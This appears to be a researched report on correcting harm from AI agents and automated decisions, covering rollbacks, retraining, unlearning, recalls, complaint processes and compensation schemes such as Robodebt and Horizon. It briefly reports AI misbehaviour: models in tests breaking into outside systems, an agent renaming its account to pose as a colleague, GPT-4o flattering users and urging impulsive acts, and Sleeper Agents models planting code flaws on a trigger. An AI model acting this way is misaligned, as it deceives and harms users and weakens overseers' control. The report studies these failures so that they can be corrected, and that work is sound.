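The large improvement came from changing the services the agents used. If each request carries a unique label, a server can recognise a repeated request and ignore it. Only three of the 12 services did this at first, and adding labels to requests raised the commercial models' recovery rate to 33%. When all 12 services ignored repeated requests, the rate reached 97%. A payment company may therefore be able to prevent double charges more reliably than the agent's developer can.

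Faults in the middle of a change were harder to repair. In four tasks where the system had made only part of a change, retrying never worked. Checking the current state before retrying worked 26% of the time, and all of those successes came from a single task.

These figures come from simulations, and they measure recovery from a broken connection rather than from a bad decision. If the furniture shop's agent pays the disputed invoice exactly once, it passes a test for duplicate payments, but the shop still has to get its money back.

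Agents must also notice that something is wrong. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the mistake before the run failed, but the agents usually did nothing about it. A problem was flagged in 31% of the runs, but no response removed the error. The study covered only failed runs, so it does not show that agents never recover. Claude, an AI model, annotated the records, with high confidence in only 38 of them.

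Restoring the agent's earlier state would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again. Restoring the agent also does not undo its effects on the outside world. In Wang and colleagues' example from a simulated software company, an agent needed to contact a colleague called Alex Turner. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent its question to someone else and waited for a reply until the run ended. Resetting the agent would clear its mistaken belief but leave the account with the wrong name.

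Resetting an agent can add to the harm. Wang and colleagues cite demonstrations in which a restored agent repeated a payment because it had no record of making the first one. The record of an agent's external actions therefore needs to survive a reset.

Recovery can also be faster when software follows a log instead of relying on a language model to work out what to do. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Leymann and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that records actions and runs their compensating transactions. On complex problems, it was at least 1.5 to 8 times better than recovery led by a language model, both in speed and in the amount of text the model had to process. A quick reversal leaves other people less time to act on a mistake, but these figures do not measure how much of the harm a reversal undoes.

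### Returning to an older model

Undoing an action does not stop the agent from repeating it. The quickest correction is often to restore an earlier version of the model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o when it was ChatGPT's default model.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering. The model endorsed users' doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and the next day began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI suggested that several changes had combined to cause the problem, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers.

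Before the release, some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI went ahead because its other tests looked good and users in a trial seemed to like the update. Its release checks did not include a specific test for flattery, and OpenAI promised to add one.

The rollback was fast because OpenAI had kept the older model and ran ChatGPT on its own servers. It removed the update, but not the faults that the older model already had. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, are suing OpenAI over his conversations with GPT-4o. He died on 11 April 2025, two weeks before the faulty update, so reversing it could not have fixed whatever happened in those conversations.

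### Taking a model out of service

Withdrawing a model goes further, because it stops the model from making more mistakes in that service, but it can be hard to sustain. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then brought it back for paying users within days after many of them complained. OpenAI was replacing an old product rather than correcting a fault, but the complaints show that users may resist losing a model they are attached to. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026.

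A developer has less control over an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. In late 2025, Google removed its open-weight model Gemma from AI Studio, a website where developers try Google's models, after Senator Marsha Blackburn complained that Gemma had invented an accusation of sexual misconduct against her. People who had already downloaded Gemma could still use it. Even a model that never leaves its developer's computers can be hard to withdraw completely, as OpenAI found with the models that had attacked Hugging Face.

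### Retraining may fix only the known failure

A developer that wants to keep a model can train it to behave differently, but it is difficult to change its behaviour in situations the training did not cover.

In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic tested ways to correct misbehaviour in older Claude models. Training a model directly on cases like those in a test of fictional dilemmas improved its score on that test, but not its behaviour in separate audits. Training a model to advise people who faced ethical dilemmas worked better, and cut the model's own misbehaviour on the test to about zero. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, and on stories about AI systems behaving well, also helped.

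This is encouraging because it suggests that a model can learn something broader than which answers pass a test. But in December 2026, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Some kinds of training carry over to new situations, but a developer cannot assume that a particular correction will.

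If a developer responded to the PocketOS case by training its model on hundreds of examples about storage volumes, the model might stop deleting volumes but still use a token it found in an unrelated file to close a customer's account. To check for this, the developer would have to test the model on different tools and tasks, preferably with cases that the people who retrained it had not seen.

Bad behaviour can also survive retraining unnoticed. For *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. Training against prompts that provoked bad behaviour sometimes taught models to recognise their trigger more precisely, which made the problem harder to find. Good results on the usual tests can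 therefore be misleading, though the experiment does not show how often such faults arise by accident, because the researchers planted this one.

### Removing what a model has learned

Sometimes the problem is information in the model, such as private data or instructions for making a weapon. Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen that information. The surest method is to train a new model without it, but this is very expensive for a large model, so most researchers have looked for ways to adjust the existing one.

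These adjustments often hide knowledge rather than remove it. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024), Zhang and colleagues tested unlearned models before and after quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory. Models unlearned with methods designed to keep them useful retained an average of 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to forget before quantization and 83% after it. This is probably because unlearning had changed the numbers so slightly that rounding them brought back the old values.

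In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger took models that had supposedly forgotten a set of facts, retrained them on some of those facts, and asked about the rest. The retrained facts should not have helped the models guess the others. The models still recovered 88% of their original accuracy on those other facts, so most of the information must still have been in the weights.

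Leaving dangerous material out of the training data holds up better than trying to remove the knowledge later. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues filtered out text about biological threats before training their models. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on such text, far more than models treated after training. But the filtered models could still use the information if it appeared in a prompt, and an agent with a search tool might find it for itself.

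An imperfect method of removing someone's private data from a model may be enough to stop an ordinary chatbot from repeating their home address, provided the developer keeps control of the model. It protects them much less if strangers can download and retrain the model. No removal method can take back an answer that the model has already given to someone else.

### When a regulator orders deletion

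The FTC, the US consumer protection agency, has ordered companies to delete models as well as the data used to build them. According to the FTC, the photo storage company Everalbum misled users about its app's facial recognition feature and kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts. Its 2021 settlement required it to delete those photos, the facial data it had collected without consent, and any facial recognition models it had built with users' photos.

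Such an order stops a company from keeping the product of its misconduct, which deleting only the photos would not do. In the UN principles' terms, it is closer to satisfaction than to compensation. Everalbum's users received no money under the settlement.

The FTC's 2023 case against Rite Aid concerned more direct injuries. Rite Aid's facial recognition system wrongly flagged customers as suspected shoplifters, and staff followed them, searched them or told them to leave. They searched one girl who was 11. Besides imposing the five-year ban, the order required Rite Aid to delete the images and any models built from them, and to tell other companies that had received the images to do the same.

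Compliance is difficult to check because outsiders can't see whether a company has kept a copy. Everalbum had to confirm the deletion in a sworn statement. A false statement would expose the company to penalties, but the FTC would first need a reason to doubt it. In Rite Aid's case, full deletion also depended on suppliers. An independent inspector with access to storage systems and model training records could provide stronger evidence, though not proof.

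Deleting a large general-purpose model would also affect many more people than deleting Everalbum's. Thousands of businesses may depend on it, and the unlawful data may be a tiny part of its training data. A regulator might therefore accept unlearning instead, so the weak results for unlearning matter more.

### What recalls show about checking a fix

Vehicle recalls are a more developed system for correction. In the United States, a manufacturer that finds a safety defect must report it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) and fix it free of charge. The repair may not require returning the vehicle to the factory. For example, a company that runs its own fleet of robotaxis can correct them all with a software update.

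Cruise recalled 950 vehicles for a software update in November 2023, after one of its robotaxis dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. The car had detected a collision but misclassified it, so it tried to pull over while she was underneath. The update made cars stay where they were in similar situations. Cruise had already stopped its driverless service and had not resumed it when General Motors gave up on the robotaxi business in December 2024, so the corrected software never had a long test with paying passengers.

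In December 2023, two cars from Waymo, another robotaxi company, hit the same badly towed pickup truck in Phoenix, minutes apart, because both ran software that misjudged how the truck would move. Waymo updated its fleet over the following weeks and in February 2024 filed a recall of 444 vehicles, one of several recalls it has made. Copies of an AI agent can likewise repeat the same mistake, but a single update can correct all the copies the developer controls.

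A later Waymo recall shows why someone other than the company should check whether a fix worked. In December 2025, Waymo recalled more than 3,000 vehicles that might drive past stopped school buses, which is illegal and endangers children crossing the road. Waymo had already updated the software, but the school district in Austin, Texas, which had cameras on its buses, reported five violations that occurred after Waymo told it about software changes. More violations followed the recall, and the National Transportation Safety Board opened an inquiry in January 2026.

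NHTSA can also investigate whether a correction worked. Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023 because its Autopilot system did not do enough to keep drivers attentive. Four months later, the agency began investigating whether Tesla's update was adequate, citing its own tests and crashes in updated cars.

Developers of AI agents usually judge for themselves whether their corrections work. Railway reported that its new delay would prevent a repeat of the PocketOS deletion, and OpenAI wrote its own account of what it had changed after GPT-4o. Outsiders can check Railway's claim fairly easily by deleting a test volume and trying to restore it. A change in a model's general behaviour is much harder to check, because testers can try only a small share of the situations an agent will meet. Checking such a change therefore also depends on continued reports from affected people, as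 it did in Austin, where the school district could send its own recordings to a regulator.

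## How can a company build a fair process for complaints and claims?

The Austin school district had its own recordings of the robotaxis and a regulator to send them to. A shop owner who loses two weeks' sales because of a stranger's AI agent may have neither, and the loss may be too small to justify hiring a lawyer. The owner needs a complaint process, run by a company or public body, through which affected people can report harm and seek a remedy.

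### What the UN expects of companies

The best-known standard for such processes is the United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011). The principles create no new legal duties, but they apply to every business.

Under Principle 22, a company that has caused or contributed to harm should provide a remedy or cooperate in providing one. If the harm is linked to its products only through a business relationship, the company doesn't have to provide the remedy itself, though it may choose to help.

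How this distinction applies is open to dispute when several companies are involved with an agent. OpenAI and Anthropic were running the tests in which their models broke into outside systems, so either would struggle to claim that it was merely linked to the harm. A developer that sells a general-purpose model could make that claim more easily when a customer's agent causes harm. The claim would be weaker if the developer had set the agent to send messages without asking for confirmation, because that choice may have contributed to the harm.

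Under Principle 29, companies should set up or join a complaint process for the people they may harm. The process helps a company find problems and fix them before they grow. People can use it without alleging a human rights abuse, so a claim for lost sales qualifies. A company should not use the process to stop anyone from going to court.

The UN human rights office (OHCHR) applies these principles to technology companies through its B-Tech project. The project's papers on remedy include *Designing and implementing effective company-based grievance mechanisms* (2021), which treats company processes as an important way to deliver remedies. Others share the title *Access to remedy and the technology sector* (2021). One of these, on basic concepts, calls for "the same focus, determination, investment and ingenuity" that companies bring to technology. Another argues that remedy depends on many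 different actors. Even an AI company with an excellent complaints process may need a marketplace, bank or hospital to reverse what its agent did. The Guiding Principles treat courts and public complaint bodies as the foundation of remedy, with company processes offering help at an early stage.

### Eight criteria for a complaint process

Principle 31 lists eight criteria for an effective process. The first seven apply to any complaint process outside the courts, and the eighth applies only to those that companies help run. The right-hand column suggests what each could require of an AI company.

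| Criterion | Meaning | Possible requirement for an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | People trust the process, and someone answers for its fairness | The team that builds or sells the agent cannot reject a claim |
| Accessible | Affected people know about it and can get help to use it | Anyone can complain online, by phone or by post, without an account |
| Predictable | The steps, time limits and possible outcomes are known | The company publishes its deadlines and the remedies it offers |
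| Equitable | Both sides have fair access to information and advice | The claimant receives the relevant part of the agent's log, with an explanation |
| Transparent | Claimants can follow their case, and the public can judge the results | The company publishes how many claims it received, upheld and paid |
| Compatible with rights | Outcomes respect human rights | A settlement cannot stop the claimant from reporting a danger to a regulator |
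| Source of learning | Complaints help prevent further harm | Engineers review each upheld claim and search for others harmed in the same way |
| Based on dialogue | Users help design the process, and the parties try to agree | Small businesses and other likely claimants test the process before it opens |

According to the UN commentary on the eighth criterion, a company cannot legitimately decide the outcome of a complaint against it by itself. It should try to reach agreement with the claimant, and if the dispute needs a ruling, an independent third party should give it.

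### A shop owner's claim

Suppose the shop owner sells handmade lamps through an online marketplace. A brand-protection company, hired by manufacturers to find counterfeits, uses an AI agent to search marketplaces and report suspected copies. The agent matches a photo of the owner's best-selling lamp to a manufacturer's design and sends the marketplace an infringement notice. The marketplace removes the listing. The owner had been selling the lamp for two years before the manufacturer's version appeared.

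The brand-protection company is the deployer, and the owner has never heard of it. The UN principles leave the detailed procedure to companies. The procedure below is one way to meet the principles' criteria, and its time limits and sums are illustrations.

The owner first needs to know where to complain, so the agent's notice should name the deployer and include a reference number and a link to the complaint page. The marketplace should pass these details on to the owner. The complaint form should ask what happened, what the owner lost and what they want done. It should not require a customer account or proof that an AI agent was involved. The UN commentary lists language, literacy, cost and fear of reprisals among the barriers to complaining. A small seller might reasonably fear that complaining will lead to more infringement notices, so the deployer should promise not to monitor the shop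 more closely because of the claim.

Even if the deployer thinks the developer or the marketplace is at fault, it should keep the claim open until one of them accepts it.

Next, staff decide how urgent the claim is. Principle 24 gives priority to the most severe harms and to those that a delay would make impossible to remedy. A threat to someone's life or a continuing leak of private data needs a response within hours. The missing listing costs the owner more each day, so it should come before a claim for a fixed sum. Within two working days, the deployer provisionally withdraws its notice and asks the marketplace to restore the listing. The lamp might really be a copy, but a few more weeks on sale would usually do the manufacturer little damage. If the notice had been about a fire risk, the listing should stay down while the deployer speeds up its review.

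The deployer also saves the agent's records as soon as the claim arrives. It gives the owner the notice, the photos the agent compared, and an explanation of what the agent checked and whether a person approved the notice. Here, the log shows that the agent never looked up when the owner first sold the lamp. The deployer can remove the manufacturer's confidential information from the owner's copy but should show the full record to whoever decides the claim. The developer may hold some records that the deployer doesn't, so before putting the agent to work, the deployer needs a contract that gives it access to them.

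The UN principles do not specify who has to prove what. It would be fair to ask the owner to show that the listing disappeared after the deployer's notice and that sales fell, since the owner has the marketplace's messages and the sales figures. The deployer should then have to show that the notice was justified, because it controls the evidence about its agent. If the deployer has lost the relevant log or will not produce it, the decision-maker should assume that the log would have supported the owner. This rule could attract false claims, but the deployer can check the sales figures with the marketplace if the owner gives permission.

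A deployer can choose to pay whenever its agent sends an unjustified notice, even if the law would require proof of fault. That would avoid a long argument about whether somebody should have foreseen the mistake.

A member of the deployer's staff first tries to agree a remedy with the owner. If they cannot agree, an independent adjudicator decides. An outside body should choose the adjudicator and pay them the same fee whoever wins, from a fund the deployer contributes to. The deployer promises in advance to follow the decision, but the owner can reject it and go to court. A full hearing could cost more than the lamps, so the adjudicator should normally decide small claims from documents and deal with similar ones together.

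Restoring the listing is restitution, but it does not make up for the lost sales. Suppose the owner normally sells five lamps a day and makes €24 on each. The listing was down for 12 days, so the lost profit is €1,440. The following week, the shop sold five more lamps than usual, probably to customers who had waited, which reduces the loss by €120. The deployer should pay €1,320, plus any costs the owner had in complaining. It should also apologise and ask the marketplace to erase any penalty from the shop's record. Other claims need different remedies, such as medical care after an injury, and a company might use flat payments for very small losses.

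| Stage | Illustrative time limit |
|---|---|
| Acknowledge the claim and give a reference number | 1 working day |
| Stop harm that is still growing | 2 working days |
| Give the claimant the relevant records | 10 working days |
| Make an offer, or explain a refusal | 20 working days |
| Issue an independent decision, if needed | 90 days after the claim |

If the owner thinks the adjudicator was wrong to subtract €120, a second adjudicator could hear an appeal based on a clear error or new evidence. Laws often set a deadline for suing, so the deployer should agree not to count the time spent on the complaint toward that deadline.

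Finally, the claim goes to the people who can correct the agent. They might have it check when a product first went on sale before sending a notice. They should also search its earlier notices for the same mistake and write to the other sellers affected, so that those who never complained can also get a remedy. Some may not know why their listings disappeared.

Oxfam America warns that companies often run complaint processes as a compliance exercise, with little involvement from the people they are meant to serve and too much attention to closing cases. A deployer could report that it closed 98% of claims in 20 days even if it had rejected nearly all of them, so it should also publish what claimants asked for and what they received.

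### Anthropic's channels for outsiders

Anthropic runs several public channels for complaints, some of which are open to people who don't use its products. Rights holders can report a user for infringing their copyright, by form or by post. In *I think a user is infringing my copyright or other intellectual property*, Anthropic promises "appropriate action", which may include closing the accounts of repeat infringers. Its *Online Safety Contacts* page gives an address for users in the EU and shows people where to request the removal of content. For Australia, *Report a concern* explains how to complain about harmful material and refers people to the eSafety Commissioner, the national online safety regulator.

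These channels mainly concern content, but the shop owner's complaint is about something an agent did. Other invitations to report problems are meant to improve the models. Anthropic has asked people in its documentation to report wrong, biased or offensive answers so that it can "continue to learn and make improvements", and it invites reports of safety problems through its help centre for a similar reason. A report may lead to a correction, but in neither case does Anthropic promise the sender a decision or a remedy.

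Anthropic may still help someone who writes with a serious claim, and it did approach the organisations its models had entered. But the shop owner could not tell from these invitations who would decide a claim for lost sales, how long the decision would take or what they might receive.

The deployer would usually be a better first contact than the developer, because it chose the agent's task and knows which notices it sent. But an outsider may not know who the deployer is. A developer could help by accepting complaints from anyone, identifying the deployer, forwarding the complaint and confirming that the deployer has taken it on.

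### Millions of appeals under the Digital Services Act

The largest body of evidence on complaint processes in technology comes from the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), a law on online services. Users who disagree with a platform's decision about a post or an account can appeal to the platform, and can also take the dispute to a certified out-of-court body. Users usually pay nothing for this, and the platforms cover the costs. The body's decisions are not binding, but platforms must deal with them in good faith.

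The European Commission published figures for the platforms' own reviews and for the outside bodies in *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Appeals Centre Europe, one of those bodies, published more recent results in *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026). User Rights, another of the bodies, reported on its own cases in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, an article by Eder, Russo and colleagues.

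| Who reviewed the decision | Period | Volume | Decisions reversed or found unjustified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platforms themselves | First two years of the DSA | 165 million appeals | 30% |
| Out-of-court bodies (Facebook, Instagram and TikTok cases) | First half of 2025 | More than 1,800 disputes | 52% of closed cases |
| User Rights | 2025 | 8,749 cases received | 84.4% of concluded cases |
| Appeals Centre Europe | October 2025 to September 2026 | 43,000 disputes received | 74% where it could review the content |

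A company that reviews its own decisions will therefore reverse many of them, and outside reviewers will find further mistakes. But the percentages do not show how often platforms are wrong overall, because people mostly appeal decisions they think are mistaken. The bodies also handle different disputes and count them differently. User Rights' 84.4% includes cases the complainant won because the platform had not supplied information. When User Rights did a full legal review, it disagreed with the platform in 72.1% of cases.

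Averages can also hide poor results for people harmed by someone else's behaviour. HateAid, a German organisation that supports targets of online abuse, tested how platforms handled reports of illegal content. According to *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)*, a parliamentary question from the MEP Pascal Arimont (2026), 24% of HateAid's internal complaints against negative decisions succeeded in 2024, but only 7.2% did in 2025. For the second half of 2025, Kieran Maynard's *DSA appeals* calculated from the platforms' own reports that they had fully or partly reversed their decisions in 39.1% of the complaints they resolved. Someone whose post a platform has removed may therefore have a much better chance than someone asking it to act against another user. The shop owner could be in either position, as a seller challenging the marketplace or as an outsider complaining about another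 company's agent.

### Missing evidence and ignored decisions

An independent reviewer can do little without the evidence. According to Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026), which covers April 2025 to March 2026, the centre checks that a dispute is eligible and then asks the platform for the content. If it receives nothing within 30 days, it may decide in the user's favour by default.

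The centre made more than 10,200 decisions in that year, and 72% of them were default decisions. After reviewing the content, it overturned the platform's decision in 1,714 cases and upheld it in 1,193. The problem was worst in disputes over suspended accounts. More than 5,000 were eligible, but the centre had received the content and reached a decision in fewer than 150.

A default decision in the user's favour may change nothing, and the centre says frustrated users write to it every week. The rule suggested for the shop owner's claim, that missing records count against the deployer, would fail in the same way unless the deployer had already agreed to be bound by the result.

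The centre's November 2026 report shows that evidence was still missing. Google sent it two pieces of content in response to more than 850 requests between October 2025 and September 2026. *YouTube criticised for poor cooperation in EU content dispute cases*, in The Sun (Malaysia), reports that YouTube, which Google owns, argued in 2025 that the centre lacked the privacy safeguards needed for sharing user data. An AI company could raise the same objection about an agent's logs, which may contain other people's emails or customer records. Before the first claim arrives, the company should agree with the adjudicator on how to share and protect such data.

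Platforms also differ in how often they follow decisions. Eder and colleagues report that the final treatment of content matched User Rights' recommendation in nearly 90% of cases at TikTok but only about 13% at Meta. They also found that users got what they wanted in 69% of cases at TikTok, 53% at LinkedIn and below 7% at Meta. Two of the five people who wrote the article work for User Rights, so they were partly assessing their own organisation. Users can choose which body hears their dispute, and a body funded by platform fees may gain business if it has a reputation for siding with users. An AI company should therefore let neither claimants nor its own managers choose the adjudicator for a particular case.

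A simple conversation can often help settle a complaint without a ruling. At the start of a case, User Rights sends the user's explanation to the platform, which can then change its decision. This settled 35.8% of completed cases, although the share was over half at one platform and about 2% at another. Similarly, the shop owner might only need to show the deployer an old photo of the lamp.

Speed is a weaker point. Appeals Centre Europe took an average of 65 days per case in the year to March 2026, and has since cut that by two weeks. In December 2025, a Czech photographer challenged Facebook's removal of an artistic nude, and got the photo back in March 2026. That wait may be tolerable for a photo, but it would cost the lamp seller thousands of euros unless the listing was restored in the meantime. The DSA figures also concern disputes over content and accounts, so they provide little evidence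 of how well such a process could value and pay for lost income.

### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board has more power over individual cases but hears far fewer of them. It began work in 2020 and reviews selected decisions to remove posts or leave them up. Meta must carry out its rulings, according to the Oversight Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions*. The Board also makes non-binding recommendations about Meta's wider rules. Turner (2026) reports in *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* that Meta had responded to 326 of these by December 2025, though Meta can respond by declining a recommendation.

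Most users' problems never reach the Board. In late 2025, people could ask it to review the removal of a post but not the suspension of an account, according to Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board wants to expand its powers in 2026*. Suspensions became the most common type of dispute at Appeals Centre Europe soon after it began accepting them. In June 2026, the Board said Meta's handling of account bans raised "serious questions" about due process, according to MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process* (2026).

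The Board has since addressed an open letter to the people building AI, *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (October 2026). The Board's history suggests that an AI company could use such a board for difficult cases that affect many people. Ordinary adjudicators could handle the rest, such as a claim for €1,320, which a board that chooses a few important cases would probably never hear.

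### The Porgera mine and the price of a waiver

Critics of company-run processes argue that companies judge their own cases and then pay victims to give up their right to sue. The best-known dispute over this involves Barrick Gold, a large mining company that created a scheme to compensate women for rapes, including gang rapes, at its Porgera gold mine in Papua New Guinea. Women who accepted a remedy package had to waive civil claims against the company.

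*Righting Wrongs?* (2015), a three-year study of the scheme by human rights clinics at Columbia Law School and Harvard, concluded that the effort to provide packages to 120 survivors was flawed from the start. The company had designed the process itself. The clinics suggested that companies, survivors and communities design such schemes together, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's summary of the study.

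The consultancy Enodo Rights was kinder to Barrick in *Pillar III on the Ground* (2016). It praised the scheme's design for its "rare ambition" and judged the remedies equitable, even generous, under international law. But it found that mistakes in carrying out the scheme exposed women to a process that they did not understand and that did not adequately protect them. Many were left "disaffected, stigmatized and abused". Enodo held that international organisations involved in the dispute shared responsibility for this.

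EarthRights International, which had given Enodo information, saw valuable lessons in the assessment but found some of its observations "deeply troubling". In *Rights-Compatible Remedy*, Yousuf Aftab (2016) defended Enodo's work. The critics had ties to one another, since EarthRights had worked with the two clinics and some of its former staff worked there. Still, the clinics and Enodo agreed that the process had failed many of the women it was meant to help. They disagreed mainly about whether its design was to blame. Enodo's findings show that fair payments do not make up for a process that claimants cannot understand.

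Company schemes can pay people who have no realistic chance in court, and they may pay years earlier than a court would. A company may understandably want a waiver, because otherwise it might pay for the same loss twice. In 2013 the UN human rights office considered the Porgera waiver and found no absolute ban on such terms, but it said companies should avoid them as far as possible.

An AI company usually doesn't need a waiver to avoid paying twice. It can agree with the claimant that a court should subtract the earlier payment from any later award. The lamp seller could then accept €1,320 and still sue for more. If the company insists on a waiver for a large settlement, it should pay for a lawyer of the claimant's choice and allow time to reconsider. The waiver should cover only the loss the payment was meant to settle. For example, a waiver limited to 12 days of lamp sales would leave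 the seller free to claim again if the marketplace later closed the whole shop because of the same false notice.

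## What have compensation schemes for faulty automated decisions shown?

Governments and public bodies have run the largest compensation schemes for harm from automated decisions. The systems at fault were mostly simple programs, such as an averaging formula or an accounting package, and none was an AI agent. The schemes are still relevant because each had to find thousands of people who had been harmed, work out what they had lost and pay them.

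### Robodebt and its two settlements

Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from about July 2015 to November 2019. It compared the income that welfare recipients had reported each fortnight with their tax records, which cover longer periods, by spreading the income in those records evenly over the period. Suppose a student earned A$26,000 in six months of work, then claimed benefits for the other six months while earning nothing. Averaging gives the student A$1,000 in every fortnight of the year, so they appear to have hidden income while on benefits. The scheme issued debts to people who could not explain the difference.

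The federal government asserted at least A$1.763 billion of unlawful debts against about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, according to the Federal Court judgment in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026). The broadcaster SBS puts the number of people at 526,000. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that income averaging might be unlawful, and a tribunal repeatedly rejected it. A royal commission later found that the scheme's unfairness and probable illegality were apparent by early 2017, nearly three years before it ended.

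Most refunds followed in late 2020. An initial class action settlement added about A$112 million, which the government paid in September 2022. According to Services Australia's *Robodebt class action settlement*, the payments resembled the interest people could have earned on the money they had paid. They did not compensate people for illness or the loss of a home.

The royal commission published thousands of documents, many of which the victims' lawyers had not seen when they settled. These supported a more serious claim, that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had not cared whether it was. Two victims sought to appeal, and in 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation, plus A$13.5 million for legal costs and up to A$60 million to administer the payments. The agreement admits no liability, although Attorney-General Rowland called the scheme "illegal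 and immoral" in the press release *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement*.

Beach approved the agreement in June 2026. He allowed the company that had funded the appeal to take A$35 million of the compensation, about half of what it wanted. Around 125,000 people had registered for a share, according to The New Daily (2026). Most can choose between two routes:

- A fixed payment is A$1,750 for people who repaid more than they owed, with no further proof. Others can get A$1,000 if they show that the false debt caused them some loss.
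- An individual assessment can bring much more, but the claimant has to provide evidence. Payments for psychiatric illness stop at A$50,000, and those for distress and inconvenience at A$20,000.

Most of this money was still unpaid as of the latest official update, on 21 October 2026. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* lists October 2026 to March 2027 as the period for the fixed payments and mid-2028 as the date for the first individual payments.

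### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

Dutch tax officials wrongly demanded childcare benefits back from tens of thousands of parents, often reclaiming a whole year's benefit over a small error. From 2013, they used a risk-scoring model that learned from past cases to help choose which applications to check. One of its inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen (Amnesty International, *Xenophobic Machines*, 2021). But officials and a harsh reading of the law caused much of the harm.

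The national ombudsman criticised the treatment of one group of parents in 2017. The government promised victims a flat €30,000 in December 2020 and resigned the following month.

Parents go through up to three stages. The first is a quick test of whether they qualify for the €30,000. The second is an individual assessment of the wrongful demands and the damage they caused, and parents receive more if the total exceeds €30,000. Parents with further losses can then claim for them separately.

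By the end of 2025, the Dutch state had recognised 43,753 victims, according to government answers published by the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament (*Lijst van vragen en antwoorden*, 2026). About 60% of those assessed received exactly €30,000, and the average was about €40,400. About a third of all recognised victims, 14,805 parents, had failed the quick test and were recognised only after an individual assessment, so the flat payment was not fast for them.

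The later stages have been much slower. By March 2026, about 19,000 parents had claimed for further losses, but only about 3,300 had finished that stage. At the end of 2025, 8,703 objections were still unresolved. Courts had set the compensation office a deadline for a decision 17,937 times, and it had missed 14,083 of those deadlines.

The government wants to make every eligible parent an offer by the end of 2027. That target is at risk, according to an October letter to parliament reproduced in 1848.nl's *Versnellingsmaatregelen afhandeling bezwaar en aanvullende schade* (2026). Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026) reports that one foundation handling claims completes about 300 a month and needs to reach at least 675.

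The whole operation had cost about €6.9 billion by the end of 2025, of which only about €1.7 billion went on the flat payments and individual assessments. The rest covered overhead, but also paid off victims' private arrears and funded other help for families.

### MiDAS and the false fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency began using a system called MiDAS in October 2013. MiDAS compared claimants' information with their employers' records and treated mismatches as possible fraud. It then sent claimants questions, which some never saw because they no longer checked their online accounts. If a claimant didn't reply in time, MiDAS could issue a fraud finding by itself. The penalty was up to four times the supposed overpayment, and the state collected it from wages and tax refunds.

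The best-known error rate for MiDAS is 93%, from an early review of 22,427 automated findings. Robert Charette's *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System* (2018) reports a fuller review, in which 85% of the 40,195 findings made by the software alone were wrong, compared with 44% of the 22,589 in which staff had taken some part. Thousands of people were therefore falsely accused even when staff were involved.

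The agency stopped fully automated findings in 2015 and had refunded about $21 million by 2017. But the state fought a class action for compensation for seven years, arguing that the victims had sued too late and could not claim money for a breach of their constitutional rights. Michigan's Supreme Court rejected the second argument in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* in July 2022, and the state agreed to pay $20 million that October.

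Charette's figures imply about 44,000 false findings. Split equally, the settlement would come to about $450 per finding before legal costs. The actual shares differed because the state had not taken money from everyone it accused. Even so, the fund was small for people who had lost wages, credit or homes.

### Horizon and the £75,000 offer

In 1999, the British Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system whose faults made money appear to be missing from branches. The Post Office held the sub-postmasters who ran the branches responsible, and many paid the supposed shortfalls themselves. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon evidence.

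The Post Office defended the system until December 2019, when it lost a High Court case and settled with 555 claimants for £57.75 million. Legal and funding costs took most of that sum, so the government later set up a new scheme for the same group.

By 31 July 2026, the Post Office Horizon schemes had paid about £1,666 million to more than 13,300 claimants, according to the UK government's *Post Office Horizon financial redress data as of 31 July 2026* (2026). The main scheme, for people who had covered shortfalls, had settled 12,260 of 14,609 claims. The other 2,349 claimants were still waiting for an offer or had not accepted one. In the scheme for the High Court group, 35 of 492 people had not settled. Of 535 full claims over convictions, 30 remained open.

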